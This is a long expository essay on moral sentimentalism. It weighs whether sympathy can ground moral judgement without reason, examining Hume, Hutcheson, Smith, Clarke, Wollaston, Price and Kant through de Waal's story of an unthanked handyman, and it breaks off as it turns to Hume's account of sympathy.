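# Moral Sentimentalism: Whether Sympathy Can Ground Moral Judgement Without Reason

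## What the question asks

Moral sentimentalism is a family of views on which human feelings, desires and emotional dispositions (which philosophers call "sentiments") explain moral judgements, constitute them, make them true or justify them. Rationalists hold that people know or establish moral distinctions by reason, without depending on sentiment. The dispute took its modern shape in eighteenth-century Britain. *Moral sentimentalism* (Gert, 2015) identifies its usual representatives as David Hume, the arch sentimentalist, and Immanuel Kant, the arch rationalist. Hume and Adam Smith also made the narrower claim that moral feeling comes from sympathy, by which they meant coming to feel as another person feels, or as one would feel in that person's place.

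### The handyman

J. is a handyman in a small French seaside town, skilled enough to build a house by himself and generous with his help. A neighbour he barely knew kept asking him how to put a skylight in a roof. J. spent the whole day on it, until late in the evening, doing nearly all the work because the neighbour could hardly hold a hammer. At midday the neighbour's wife came, cooked lunch and ate it with her husband without offering J. anything. J. asked for no money, though the labour would normally have cost more than 600 euros. A few days later the neighbour mentioned a scuba diving course, priced at about 150 euros, and said it would be fun to take it together. When J., seeing an opening for a return gift, said he would love to come but didn't have the money, the neighbour went alone.

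The primatologist Frans de Waal tells this story in *The Age of Empathy* (2009), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) starts from it because most readers both feel something against the neighbour and think he acted wrongly. The feeling and the judgement usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A tired reader may condemn the neighbour without feeling much. Another may learn that J. already owed the neighbour a large favour, withdraw the judgement, and stay irritated. The question is how the two are related. Sentimentalists agree that feeling has the leading role in morality, but disagree about which parts of morality depend on it.

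### Four theses

The first question is why a reader thinks the neighbour did wrong. Explanatory sentimentalists answer that emotions are fundamentally what produces such thoughts. Nobody denies that emotions influence moral judgement, as Kauppinen (2012) points out in *Sentimentalism*, but explanatory sentimentalists hold that they are necessary, either for making the individual judgement or for having the capacity to make moral judgements at all. The second option leaves room for the tired reader. She may be applying a rule about people who take and never give, and the sentimentalist can say that she learned the rule through earlier anger. The opposing thesis is that reason is the source of moral judgement. *The many moral rationalisms* (2018), a collection of essays, lists this first among the four theses it treats as the core of rationalism.

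Judgement sentimentalism concerns what it is to think "he acted wrongly". The thought might be like believing that Pluto is a planet, or it might be more like wanting to hit a computer that isn't working. Some judgement sentimentalists hold a view closer to the second, on which thinking that the neighbour acted wrongly is, at least in part, being against what he did. Others say that the thought is a belief about feelings, for instance that any impartial onlooker would resent him. Judgement sentimentalism has no clear rationalist opposite. The first version is opposed to cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs and so can be true or false, but sentimentalists who hold the second version are cognitivists themselves.

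If the verdict is correct, something presumably makes it correct, and metaphysical sentimentalists look for it in human responses. On their view, the wrongness of the neighbour's conduct depends on the reactions it causes or deserves, somewhat as the disgustingness of rotten food depends on the people it disgusts. Some go further and treat the wrongness as something our feelings project onto the act. Realists reply that his conduct would be wrong whatever anyone felt or was disposed to feel. Error theorists reply that nothing makes it wrong and that all verdicts of this kind are mistaken. Rationalists hold that practical reason, meaning reasoning about what to do, settles what morality requires.

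Epistemic sentimentalism is about moral knowledge. Epistemic sentimentalists say that if someone challenges the verdict on the neighbour, a suitable emotion entitles a reader to keep it, or at least plays a central part in doing so. On their view, indignation can support the belief that he acted wrongly, much as the look of a car supports the belief that it is red. Rationalists hold instead that people can know moral requirements a priori, meaning that the knowledge does not rest on experience. Intuitionists, a separate group, think that some moral propositions are self-evident, so that properly understanding them gives someone enough justification to believe them.

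The remaining rationalist thesis in *The many moral rationalisms* is the normative claim that moral requirements entail valid reasons for action. The two lists don't match exactly, because sentimentalists have no corresponding thesis and have difficulty explaining such reasons. The neighbour seems quite comfortable, and it isn't obvious why onlookers' reactions should give him a reason to behave differently.

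Someone can accept one of the four theses and reject the others. A psychologist might think that anger at freeloaders evolved because it protected cooperation, that this anger produces our verdict on the neighbour, and that its origin gives us no reason to trust it. She would be an explanatory sentimentalist and a sceptic about moral knowledge. By contrast, the philosopher Sabine Roeser, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view, takes moral emotions to be direct apprehensions of moral facts. We need emotion to perceive these facts, on this view, but they do not depend on human feeling. Even philosophers who want to defend several of the theses have to argue for each one separately. Prinz (2006), in *The emotional basis of moral judgments*, first argues that to judge something wrong is to have a sentiment of disapproval towards it, and then that the bad is whatever causes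 disapproval in a community of moralisers. A reader could accept the first claim and still think that the whole community was wrong about the neighbour.

The theses support one another when held together. If wrongness depends on how people respond under good conditions, there is some reason to expect those responses to reveal it. But this is an argument from one thesis to another, and it is sound only if the first is true.

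### Sympathy, empathy, contagion and compassion

A sentimentalist needs some feeling to ground moral judgement, and sympathy is only one possible source of that feeling. The word "sympathy" can also mislead, since in ordinary English it now means being sorry for someone.

In Smith's sense, a reader sympathises with J. by imagining herself working on that roof while other people eat lunch below, and feeling slighted. *Against Empathy* (Prinz, 2011) defines empathy as feeling an emotion that one takes another person to have. J.'s sister, for example, hears the disappointment in his voice and feels disappointed too. Hume's sympathy is close to this, but Smith's is wider because it can produce a feeling that the other person lacks. Emotional contagion doesn't require any thought about what others feel, as when a guest walks into a wedding party and cheers up before considering anyone's mood.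 Compassion, which Prinz calls concern, is a response to someone's plight and need not match that person's mood. In his example, a drug addict is euphoric after taking another dose, so empathy might bring an onlooker joy, while concern makes him worry about her.

*Empathy and Moral Judgment* (Kauppinen, 2016) distinguishes affective empathy, the sharing of feeling just described, from cognitive empathy, which is imaginatively taking another's perspective. Cognitive empathy need not bring any fellow-feeling with it. For example, a competent swindler is good at imagining a victim's perspective but may feel no sympathy for the victim.

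These differences affect the verdict. De Waal's J. is an extremely nice man, so suppose that he never minded about the lunch or the diving. Then his sister has no hurt to share through empathy. If she spends the evening with him, she catches his good humour by contagion. She may still feel compassion for a brother whose good nature costs him a day's pay, but that feeling is directed at J. and includes no complaint against anybody. Of these kinds of fellow-feeling, only Smith's sympathy can still lead her to resent the neighbour, because it depends on what she would feel in J.'s position. A philosopher who says that "fellow-feeling" grounds our judgement of the neighbour must therefore specify which kind before anyone can test the claim.

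An argument for sentimentalism does not automatically support a role for sympathy. Prinz is the clearest example. He is a thoroughgoing sentimentalist who holds that moral judgements consist in feelings of praise or blame, but he thinks empathy is neither necessary for them nor much good as a guide. He observes that an onlooker who empathises with the victim of a robbery may feel vulnerable and despairing, but feels anger towards the robber. On his account, that anger is the disapproval, and it did not have to come from the victim.

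### What "ground" can mean

"Ground" might simply mean "cause". In September 2015 photographs appeared of a drowned Syrian refugee boy on a Turkish beach. Many people had known for some time that refugees were risking their lives, yet many apparently concluded only then that Europe had an obligation to take them in. Kauppinen, who gives the example, thinks that empathic feeling is the best explanation, and he regards the modest claim that empathy sometimes influences moral judgement as hardly controversial. The more ambitious claim is that whenever someone judges a situation that stirs another person's feelings, empathy with that person is among the causes of the judgement. Kauppinen doubts that anyone still defends it. Prinz objects that classifying an act as stealing is enough to make people angry, with no thought of the victim's suffering, and "sponging" would presumably do the same for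 J.'s neighbour. But the classification may provoke anger partly because of sympathy felt years earlier.

Saying that a feeling constitutes a moral judgement is different from saying that it causes one. An effect can outlast its cause, as when someone still condemns the neighbour long after calming down. But if the judgement consists in the feeling, it ends once both the feeling and the disposition to have it are gone. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, sets out an argument that sentimentalists have used for the constitutive claim, and finds it most clearly in Prinz. The argument is that emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgement, and therefore moral judgements consist in emotions. Eggers notes that this presupposes, without spelling it out, that whatever is both necessary and sufficient for a judgement also constitutes it. That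 looks doubtful as a general principle, since lightning may be both necessary and sufficient for thunder, yet thunder is not made of lightning. Even if someone had evidence that feelings and moral judgements never occur apart, it would also fit the view that the feelings cause the judgements.

The remaining sense is justification, which concerns whether a feeling gives anyone a good reason to think the verdict correct. A feeling can be a powerful cause of a verdict without being a reason for it, and Prinz thinks this is true of empathy. He argues that a harmful act is wrong because of the harm, and that the onlooker's shared distress at best draws attention to it. Most people asked to defend the verdict on the neighbour would mention the day's unpaid labour and the lunch, not their own indignation. An epistemic sentimentalist can agree that the lunch is the reason, but argue that it takes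 indignation to see an uneaten lunch as a reason for blame and not just as a fact about what happened.

### What reason might be doing

"Without reason" is at least as unclear. One use of reason is to find out the facts. The verdict on the neighbour depends on the story being true and leaving out nothing important. If J. owed the man a year's rent, the skylight looks like a repayment. If the neighbour misheard and thought J. had turned down the diving course for lack of interest, going alone looks innocent. Establishing such facts takes memory, inference and some checking, which indignation cannot replace.

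A second job is to correct a biased feeling. A reader whose brother is the neighbour will probably find excuses for him, and one who has just had her own kindness abused may be far too angry. Philosophers have disputed from early on whether it takes reason to notice such bias and allow for it. Francis Hutcheson, who held that human beings have an inborn moral sense, raised the objection against his own view in 1728. If that sense can be disordered, as a sick person's palate can, we might need to know good and evil by reason before we could tell that the sense is working. He answered by comparing the moral sense to the perception of colour. People ultimately correct a mistake about colour by working out which circumstances are good for seeing and looking again in them, not by reasoning their way to the right shade. On this model, reasoning may help us find good circumstances for judging, but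 the corrected judgement still comes from the moral sense.

Reason might also supply the moral standard itself. We would then know by reason, without relying on any sentiment, that a person who accepts a day's hard work from someone owes him something in return. Rationalists think reason can do this, and Hutcheson and Hume deny it. On Hutcheson's view, as Kauppinen summarises it, a person can use practical reason to work out which action best satisfies the preferences she already has, given the odds, but not which ultimate ends to adopt.

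"Sympathy without reason" is a different claim for each of these jobs. Hardly any sentimentalist believes in sympathy without fact-finding, and Hume certainly didn't. In his account sentiment gives the final verdict, but to prepare for it "it is often necessary, we find, that much reasoning should precede". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that contemporary epistemic sentimentalists also allow that people can reason from basic moral truths to derived ones. It's hard to see how sentimentalists could do without fact-finding, since a reader who has not followed the story has nobody to resent. Contagion could perhaps operate without any grasp of the facts, but it involves no moral judgement.

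If "without reason" means that sympathy needs no correction, a few people come close to holding this view. The contemporary sentimentalist Michael Slote accepts that moral demands are as partial as empathy is, according to Kauppinen. Hume and Smith both reject uncorrected sympathy as a standard. Hume asks for a shared point of view, and Smith appeals to an imagined impartial spectator. They leave open whether the correction comes from reason or from more feeling under social pressure.

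The two camps disagree over the claim that sympathy can ground moral judgement without a standard from reason. This claim is compatible with a great deal of reasoning, and it is harder to separate from the claim about correction than it first appears. For example, the reader whose brother put in the skylight with J.'s help decides that his being her brother should make no difference. Perhaps she decides this because people who judged by family loyalty would never agree about anyone's character, which is roughly Hume's explanation. In that case, reasoning has only led her to feel from a better point of view. But she may decide it because she thinks J. matters as much as her brother does, which is a moral principle, and a rationalist will ask which feeling she got it from.

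## The case for reason and the arguments against it

Samuel Clarke, an Anglican clergyman who worked alongside Isaac Newton, would have denied that the reader got her principle from any feeling. On his view, she knows that J. counts as much as her brother in roughly the way she knows that if one number equals another, the second equals the first. William Wollaston, Richard Price and Immanuel Kant also trace moral knowledge to reason, but they disagree about what reasoning contributes. One of Kant's examples is useful for comparing all four views. A man who needs money promises to repay a loan, knowing that he never will.

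### Rationalist accounts of a lying promise

Clarke, in *A Discourse Concerning the Being and Attributes of God*, a set of sermons from 1704 and 1705, holds that things and persons stand in necessary relations to one another, and that some ways of acting suit those relations, or are "fit", while others aren't. It is fit, for example, to save an innocent man when one can, even without having promised him anything. Such fitnesses hold before any law, agreement or divine command, and God's own will follows them. One of them is equity, the principle that whatever I judge reasonable for another person to do for me, I thereby judge reasonable for me to do for him in a like case. A borrower who would think it unreasonable for somebody to cheat him out of a loan therefore contradicts himself if he treats his own cheating as acceptable. Clarke compares him to a man who grants that two and three equal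 five but denies that five equals two and three. The only difference is that nobody can withhold assent from a plain truth he understands, whereas the borrower can see what is fit and refuse to do it.

Clarke argues for these fitnesses mainly against Thomas Hobbes, whom he reads as holding that nothing is just or unjust until people make agreements. Hobbes thinks it reasonable for people to agree not to destroy each other. Clarke replies that mutual destruction must then have been unreasonable before any agreement. This is a good argument against Hobbes but a much weaker one against a sentimentalist, who can say that people also recoiled from mutual destruction before there were agreements. Clarke also observes that readers of ancient history condemn treachery that could never have affected them. He describes those readers as full of indignation and hatred, which is what a sentimentalist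 would expect them to feel.

Wollaston, in *The Religion of Nature Delineated* (1722), tries to say more exactly how a wrong act conflicts with truth. He thinks acts can state propositions as plainly as words do. Soldiers who fire on approaching men declare that those men are enemies, and if the men are friends, the declaration is false. He holds that no act that denies a truth in this way can be right. The encyclopedia entry *Wollaston, William (1659–1724)* explains that, on this account, someone who breaks a promise falsely declares that he never made it, and an ungrateful person falsely asserts that he never received any favours.

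Hume mocks this theory in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of Book 3 of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He takes it to mean that an act is wrong if it tends to give onlookers false beliefs, and replies that adultery would then be innocent if the windows were shut. That seems unfair to Wollaston, since a lie in a locked diary is still false. Hume's charge of circularity is a stronger objection. J.'s neighbour could say openly, "J. did the whole roof for me and I'm giving him nothing," and he seems to deny no fact about the roof. His conduct contradicts a truth only if it is true that favours ought to be returned in some way, and that is the moral truth the theory was supposed to explain. Wollaston also makes the seriousness of a wrong depend partly on how important the denied truth is, and he seems to need a moral standard to say which truths are important.

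In *How Do We Know What's Right?*, an extract from his *Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758), Price argues that right and wrong are simple ideas that cannot be analysed into parts, and that we grasp them by intuition, an immediate act of the understanding. On this view, anyone who understands what the borrower is doing can see that it is wrong, without inferring this from a contradiction or a false statement. Price holds that moral principles are as necessary and eternal as those of geometry. Nesseler, in a master's thesis on Price, adds that an intuitionist of this kind takes moral truths to be independent of our beliefs and desires, and refuses to identify goodness with any natural property. Because Price does not try to explain wrongness by anything else, he avoids Wollaston's circle, but he has little to offer somebody who doesn't see that the lying promise is wrong.

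In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant asks what a person can consistently will, which requires no insight into the relations between things. The borrower first has to state his maxim, the principle he is acting on: when I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay, though I know I never shall. Then he imagines this as a universal law, so that everybody in need does the same. In that world nobody would believe such promises. He can't will his maxim together with the law, because he wants his promise to get him the money and the law would make such promises useless. He relies on other people to keep a practice going while he exempts himself from it. The argument doesn't depend on whether he would dislike living in that world, or whether his one lie would bring it about.

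The result of Kant's universal law test depends on how the maxim is worded. A man who resolves to make false promises only when shipwrecked on a Tuesday seems to pass, because such rare lies would leave the practice of promising intact. Kantians answer that the test applies to the maxim he really acts on, and that Tuesday has nothing to do with his reasons. This seems right in such a contrived case, but in other cases it can be much harder to identify a person's real maxim.

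### Saplings, incest and murder

Hume's main argument is against the view that we discover right and wrong by reason alone. In the *Treatise*, it runs roughly as follows.

1. By reasoning we can only compare ideas or infer matters of fact.
2. If we discover vice by reason alone, then vice must be either a relation that we can demonstrate by comparing ideas or a matter of fact that we can infer.
3. Vice is not a relation of that kind.
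4. Vice is not a matter of fact of that kind either.
5. Therefore we do not discover vice by reason alone.

Hume then argues by elimination that we detect vice through feeling. He holds that everything present to the mind is either an idea or an impression, and that impressions include sensations and feelings. So if comparing ideas can't reveal vice, some impression must. Even if this argument works, it doesn't show that the feeling comes from sympathy.

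For the third premise, Hume lists four relations that we can demonstrate: resemblance, contrariety, degrees of a quality, and proportions in quantity or number. All four hold between inanimate objects. He then imagines an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that overtops its parent and kills it. One thing has brought another into existence and the second has destroyed the first, and the same relations hold when a child murders a parent. If wrongness lay in those relations, the sapling would be guilty of parricide. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume repeats the argument with the Roman emperor Nero, who murdered his mother Agrippina.

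Hume anticipates the obvious answer, that trees have no will. He says the will is only the cause of the murder, as the laws of matter and motion are the cause of the sapling's growth, and different causes can produce the same relations. Fieser (2001), in *Moral Reason versus Moral Feeling*, thinks Clarke can still win this exchange by appealing to intentional action. "Intentionally kills an innocent person" describes a relation that Nero has to Agrippina and that no tree has to anything. This relation also seems to meet Hume's own condition that a moral relation must hold only between something in the mind and something outside it. A man who merely wishes his mother dead does not have this relation to her.

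The agent's knowledge also matters. Hume contrasts Nero with Oedipus, who killed Laius without knowing that Laius was his father. Hume treats this ignorance as a mistake of fact, which is not commonly criminal. If the killer's knowledge can change what a spectator feels, Clarke can equally claim that it changes which relation the killer stands in. Clarke had contrasted trees with people decades before Hume, saying that a tree that never bears fruit in good soil is far less irregular than a rational creature who makes no return to its creator.

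Hume thought his example of incest came closer to the human case. He asks why incest is criminal in human beings when the same act, with the same relations, is innocent in animals. A rationalist might say that animals lack the reason to see that it is wrong. Hume objects that this is circular, because the wrongness has to exist before anyone can see it, and so would exist in the animals' conduct whether or not they noticed it. He calls the argument "entirely decisive", and it does look decisive against someone who thinks that seeing the wrongness creates it. But a rationalist can reply instead that a dog can't govern itself by a rule, and doesn't know that its mate is its sister in any sense that would allow it to hold back. We don't blame an infant for breaking a contract for similar reasons. Making the duty depend on knowledge of kinship isn't circular, because knowing that two animals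 are related is different from knowing that their mating is wrong.

Clarke can therefore distinguish Nero from the sapling, but he still has to say why the relation he has picked out is unfit. Hume's later discussion of ingratitude is a bigger problem for him here than the tree example. When somebody repays kindness with ill will, what he gives is contrary to what he received. But the same contrariety exists when somebody repays ill will with kindness, which we often admire. Clarke can add detail until his description fits only J.'s neighbour. A reader could still accept every word of it and remain indifferent, and Hume would say that she hasn't missed any relation.

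Hume supports the fourth premise with the example of a wilful murder. However you examine it, he says, you will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but "the vice entirely escapes you" until you turn to your own feeling of disapproval. He later argues that further reasoning wouldn't help. In geometry we work out unknown relations from known ones, but in morals we must know all the relations before we judge. There is then nothing left to work out, so the verdict has to be a new feeling. He compares this with beauty. Euclid explained every property of the circle but never mentioned its beauty, because the beauty is an effect the figure has on a mind like ours.

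Price can reply that someone may know a figure is a triangle without having noticed that its angles add up to two right angles. She needs no further observation, and no feeling, to see this, because it follows necessarily from what she already knows. Perhaps the wrongness of the murder follows from the other facts in a similar way. If so, there was something left for the understanding to work out, and Hume has assumed that there wasn't.

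Hume could fairly ask rationalists for the demonstrations they promise. He complains that no one has managed a single step of them, whereas anyone who doubts the theorem about triangles can follow Euclid's proof. The rationalist's best answer is probably that mathematics also rests on unproved axioms, but people agree about the axioms of arithmetic far more than they agree about duties. Clarke replies that two colours can shade into each other so gradually that no eye can find the boundary, and still be as different as red and blue. This explains disagreement about hard cases, but it doesn't show that we know the easy ones by reason, since we would agree about them just as well if we all had similar feelings. Fieser finds the comparison with beauty stronger than the one with the sapling, arguing that the emotional part of a moral assessment is easier to notice than any rational part. That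 is some evidence for Hume, but not much, because people are often poor at noticing how they reached a conclusion.

### Where reasons for action stop

Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says that he wants to stay healthy, and that he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can't give a reason for hating pain. He might instead say that he needs health for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure, but that chain must also end, because one thing can't be desirable for the sake of another forever. Hume concludes that ultimate ends appeal entirely to our sentiments, and that virtue, which we value for its own sake, must do so too. Adam Smith argues similarly in a passage that Lander University sets as a problem for readers of Price. He says that nothing can be agreeable for its own sake unless immediate feeling makes it so, and that virtue pleases for its own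 sake.

The regress shows that some ends serve no further end, but it isn't clear that it shows anything about feeling. Proofs also have to stop somewhere, and few people conclude that we accept the axioms of geometry because of sentiment. A rationalist can say that some ends are reasonable in themselves, just as some propositions are self-evident.

Kant goes further and claims that practical reason sets an end of its own. He holds that every rational being is an end in itself, which nobody may treat merely as a means. The borrower treats the lender merely as a means, because the lender could not agree to the plan if he knew about it. If someone asks why the borrower should care about that, Kant's final answer is that the lender is a person. Hume also has a final answer, which appeals to a feeling for the happiness of mankind.

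Kant and Hume disagree about a person who lacks the relevant feeling. Kant thinks such a person is still mistaken about what he has reason to do. Hume has to deny that the person need be making any mistake of reason, and he takes the same view even of self-interest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he says it is not contrary to reason to prefer one's own acknowledged lesser good to one's greater good. Many people will find this harder to believe than the claim that reason sets some ends. Hume would reply that we can condemn such a preference without calling it unreasonable.

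### Passions that represent nothing

Another of Hume's arguments concerns what reason can assess. Reason, he says, is the discovery of truth or falsehood, and a thing can be true or false only if it agrees or disagrees with the real relations of ideas or with matters of fact. Passions, volitions and actions do neither, because they don't refer to anything beyond themselves. So they can't be true or false, and can't be contrary to reason. But actions can deserve praise or blame, so being blameable is not the same as being unreasonable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* illustrates the crucial premise about passions with anger at a friend's betrayal. On Hume's view, the anger is a response to the betrayal but doesn't represent it the way a belief about it does.

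Hume allows one apparent exception. If I want a fruit because I wrongly think it delicious, people may call my desire unreasonable, but strictly speaking, the mistake is in my belief. He adds that such mistakes are usually innocent, so they can hardly be the source of all immorality.

One can resist the premise that volitions refer to nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Hume thinks of representation as copying, and an intention has content even though it isn't a copy of anything. A woman who intends to be in Paris at noon and in Rome at noon has two intentions that can't both succeed, and it seems natural to call that a failure of reason even if neither intention is true or false. Kant needs only this kind of conflict, since his borrower's plan can't succeed alongside the law he would have to will.

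The argument also proves less than Hume wants. The same encyclopedia entry separates two rationalist claims that he attacks, that we discover good and evil by reasoning and that goodness consists in being reasonable. The argument about representation bears directly on the second claim but does little against the first, because we can discover truths by reasoning about things that are not themselves true or false, as geologists do with volcanoes. Hume thinks he can close this gap with his separate argument that morality moves people to act and reason alone never does.

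### From "is" to "ought"

At the end of the same section, Hume remarks that every author he has read begins with statements about what is the case, such as that God exists, and then suddenly starts to say what people ought to do. He says that "ought" expresses a new relation. He finds it "altogether inconceivable" how anyone could deduce this relation from entirely different ones, and asks authors to explain it.

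On the reading that dominated the twentieth century, Hume is stating the logical rule that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what ought to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other interpreters think he is describing how we first come to notice virtue and vice. On their reading, we need feeling to acquire these ideas, but once we have them we can infer from the facts that a trait is a virtue. This reading better explains why Hume often draws such inferences himself.

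Fieser applies the passage to Clarke, who, he says, states as a fact that there are eternal moral relations and then concludes that we ought to follow them. But Clarke's "fit" already means "fit to be done", so his premises include an "ought". Price starts from the idea of right, and Kant from what a rational agent must will. None of them needs to break the rule against deducing an "ought" from facts alone. They do have to explain how they know their first premises, as Hume had already demanded with his examples of the murder and the trees. The rule applies to sentimentalists too. "This act arouses disapproval in me" is a statement of fact, and it doesn't by itself imply that I ought not to do the act.

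### Burnet's letters to Hutcheson

Gilbert Burnet, a clergyman and the son of a bishop of the same name, had pressed sentimentalists on this point fifteen years before the *Treatise* was complete. In 1725 he argued in letters to the *London Journal* with Hutcheson, who had just published his theory that we approve of benevolence through a moral sense. Burnet accepted that virtue pleases us but asked whether it is reasonable to be pleased by it. Until we can answer that, he thought, the pleasure is no safe guide, since we can't tell whether the sense that produces it is a good one. He thought that benevolence pleases us because we see that it is right, and that Hutcheson had reversed the order of explanation. Burnet's view would also answer Smith's argument, since we could recognise virtue by reason and still be pleased by it for its own sake.

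Hutcheson replied by asking what "reasonable" meant. If an action is reasonable because there are truths about it, he argued, then theft is as reasonable as honesty, since there are truths about how to destroy property as well as how to preserve it. He thought we must already have some affection or moral sense to pick out the truths that favour an action. Burnet answered that some ends are reasonable in themselves, and that the good of all is self-evidently one of them. In his 1728 book, Hutcheson added that it makes no sense to call the moral sense itself morally good or evil, just as nobody calls the sense of taste itself sweet or bitter.

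Hutcheson's comparison is clever but doesn't quite meet Burnet's objection. It is fair to ask whether a palate is reliable, as Hutcheson's own example of the sick person shows, and Burnet was asking something more like that. But his question also applies to his own side. If a feeling of approval must be confirmed by reason, one may ask what confirms reason, and any answer will have to use reason. I think Burnet has a slight advantage here, but only because we can easily imagine creatures who are pleased by cruelty and can't easily imagine creatures for whom two and two really make five. Their disagreement was about whether "the good of all is worth pursuing" is more like the sum or the pleasure.

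### What survives against Clarke and against Kant

Hume's examples of the sapling and the animals fail against Clarke once he includes intention and knowledge in the relation. The argument from "is" to "ought" also fails if it is meant to show that Clarke broke a rule of logic. But Hume can still demand that Clarke show how reason finds a fully described relation unfit. Equity alone can't show this, because a borrower can consistently think that anyone may cheat a lender, even when he is the lender. Clarke therefore needs an earlier judgement that cheating is unreasonable. Hume's argument about representation also holds against Clarke's claim that iniquity in action is the same thing as contradiction in theory, since the borrower may know exactly what he is doing and contradict nothing. Clarke can fall back on Price's position that we simply see the unfitness. Hume can't refute this without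 assuming that we have no such power of insight, but Clarke then has no demonstration to offer a person who doesn't see it.

Fewer of Hume's arguments apply to Kant. The comparison with trees fails because trees have no maxims, and the claim that volitions represent nothing is irrelevant if they can conflict with one another. Hume's dilemma also assumes that reasoning consists only of comparing ideas and inferring facts, whereas Kant thinks we also use reason to decide what we can will. The regress of ends is harder for him to answer. His test of the lying promise begins with a man who already wants money, and it rules out one way of getting it without giving him anything to aim at. Kant has to rely on the claim that persons are ends in themselves to show that reason can supply an end, and the borrower can ask why his own capacity to reason commits him to valuing the lender's. Hume's argument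 that reason cannot motivate also remains a problem. Near the end of the *Groundwork*, Kant admits that no human reason can explain how pure reason can be practical, though he thinks we must act on the assumption that it is.

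## Hutcheson and Hume on how approval arises

If Hume is right that we detect vice through a feeling, he still has to say what the feeling is and why people have it. The British sentimentalists before him treated approval as something people are simply built to feel. Hume thought he could explain it by sympathy and a few general principles about how the mind connects ideas.

### A liking for one's own affections

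Anthony Ashley Cooper, the third Earl of Shaftesbury (1671–1713), observes in his *Inquiry concerning Virtue* that people have feelings about their own feelings. In the examples given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lord Shaftesbury* (2002), someone who wants to help a person in distress may notice the desire and like it, while someone who wants to hurt a rival for beating him fairly may notice that desire and dislike it. In Shaftesbury's view, a tiger can be good if its affections promote the well-being of tigers, but it can't be virtuous because it can't reflect on those affections.

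Shaftesbury sometimes calls the capacity for this liking and disliking a moral sense. He thinks no opinion can directly destroy it, since only a contrary affection can act on an affection. According to the encyclopedia, there is little evidence that he took it to be a separate faculty of the mind. He also describes the liking as directed at one's own affections, whereas a reader who condemns J.'s neighbour is judging somebody else's.

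### Hutcheson's moral sense

In *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), Hutcheson defines the moral sense more precisely. He takes moral goodness to be some quality in actions that makes people who gain nothing from them approve of and love the agent. The moral sense is our disposition to receive ideas of this kind when we observe an action, whether or not we want to. He says it involves no innate knowledge, just as a person needs no mathematics to enjoy looking at a regular figure.

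Hutcheson is arguing against people such as Hobbes and Bernard Mandeville, the author of *The Fable of the Bees*, who explain morality by self-interest. A fertile field, a comfortable house and a generous friend all benefit us, but we love only the friend. If two men do us the same service, one because he cares about us and the other because somebody forces him to, we feel quite differently about them. Bribes can't make us approve of something either. A large enough reward might get a man to cheat an orphan, but it wouldn't make the cheating look good to him, just as a doctor's advice may persuade him to swallow a nasty medicine without improving its taste.

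Hutcheson denies that self-interest explains our approval of public-spirited actions, even if they benefit everybody a little in the end. A traveller who digs up an old Greek treasure has gained more from the miser who buried it than from any ancient hero, yet he doesn't admire the miser for it. We also approve of kindness as soon as we hear of it, well before we could trace its benefits back to ourselves. These arguments are convincing against egoists, but not against Burnet or Price, who could accept all the examples and say that reason lets us see at once that kindness is right.

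Hutcheson then puts what we approve of into a formula. He writes M for the "moment", or quantity, of public good that a person produces, B for benevolence and A for ability:

M = B × A

Dividing by ability gives B = M/A, and Hutcheson identifies a person's virtue with B. Suppose a landowner could do 100 units of good and does 50, while a labourer could do 10 and does 5. The landowner has done ten times as much good, but each has a benevolence of one half, so Hutcheson thinks they deserve equal approval. If the labourer had done all 10, his benevolence would be 1, the highest possible value, and he would be more virtuous than the landowner. Hutcheson remarks that this is the only basis for the Stoic boast that an innocent creature may equal the gods in virtue.

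Hutcheson adjusts the calculation for self-interest. If the agent also expects to gain, and would otherwise have done less good, Hutcheson subtracts the interest, so that B = (M − I)/A. If the action goes against the agent's interest, Hutcheson adds it, so that B = (M + I)/A. J. gave up a day's pay to fit the skylight, so his calculated benevolence is higher than the value of the skylight alone would suggest. If he had done part of the work only because he hoped for a paid job from the neighbour, it would be lower.

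Hutcheson also uses the division by ability against the egoists. We think much better of a small kindness when we learn that it was "all the poor Agent could do", but nobody is better pleased with a barren farm on hearing that it yields as much as it can. If we approved of people only for what we might get from them, we would look at M and ignore A. This good observation doesn't depend on the arithmetic, which is less exact than it looks. We can measure B only by dividing a guess about M by a guess about A. Hutcheson half admits this when he says that his corrections for self-interest concern only the outward marks by which people judge, since they can't see into one another's hearts. He also assumes in the formula that benevolence is the whole of virtue, and accepts that prudence is therefore no virtue in someone who uses it only for himself.

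### What a basic sense leaves unexplained

Hutcheson can explain why benevolence pleases us only by saying that God made human nature that way. John Balguy, a rationalist critic, objected in 1728 that this makes virtue arbitrary, because God might have given us the opposite instincts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* reconstructs his reply, a benevolent God could have done so but wouldn't have. This doesn't help much, since on Hutcheson's own account we admire God's benevolence only because our moral sense approves of it.

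Hutcheson also leaves it unclear whether the moral sense makes actions good or detects that they are. He first writes that we call things good because they cause pleasant perceptions. In a later work he writes that we enjoy another person's virtue because it is already excellent, as we enjoy a beautiful shape because it is beautiful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the first version is circular. Hutcheson identifies each sense by the objects it responds to, and he describes the objects of the moral sense as virtue and vice. If virtue is just whatever pleases the moral sense, he hasn't said which sense he means. He also recognises many other senses, including those of beauty, honour and decency, and a "public" sense by which other people's happiness pleases us. He can add another whenever he finds another pleasure, but adding it doesn't explain why that kind of thing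 pleases us.

### How Hume's sympathy works

Hume agrees with Hutcheson that approval is a pleasure and that we can feel it without calculating our own advantage. But he tries to derive it from sympathy, a process that also helps to explain pride, envy and the love of reputation. He explains how sympathy works, step by step, in *Of the love of fame*, a section from Book 2 of the *Treatise*.

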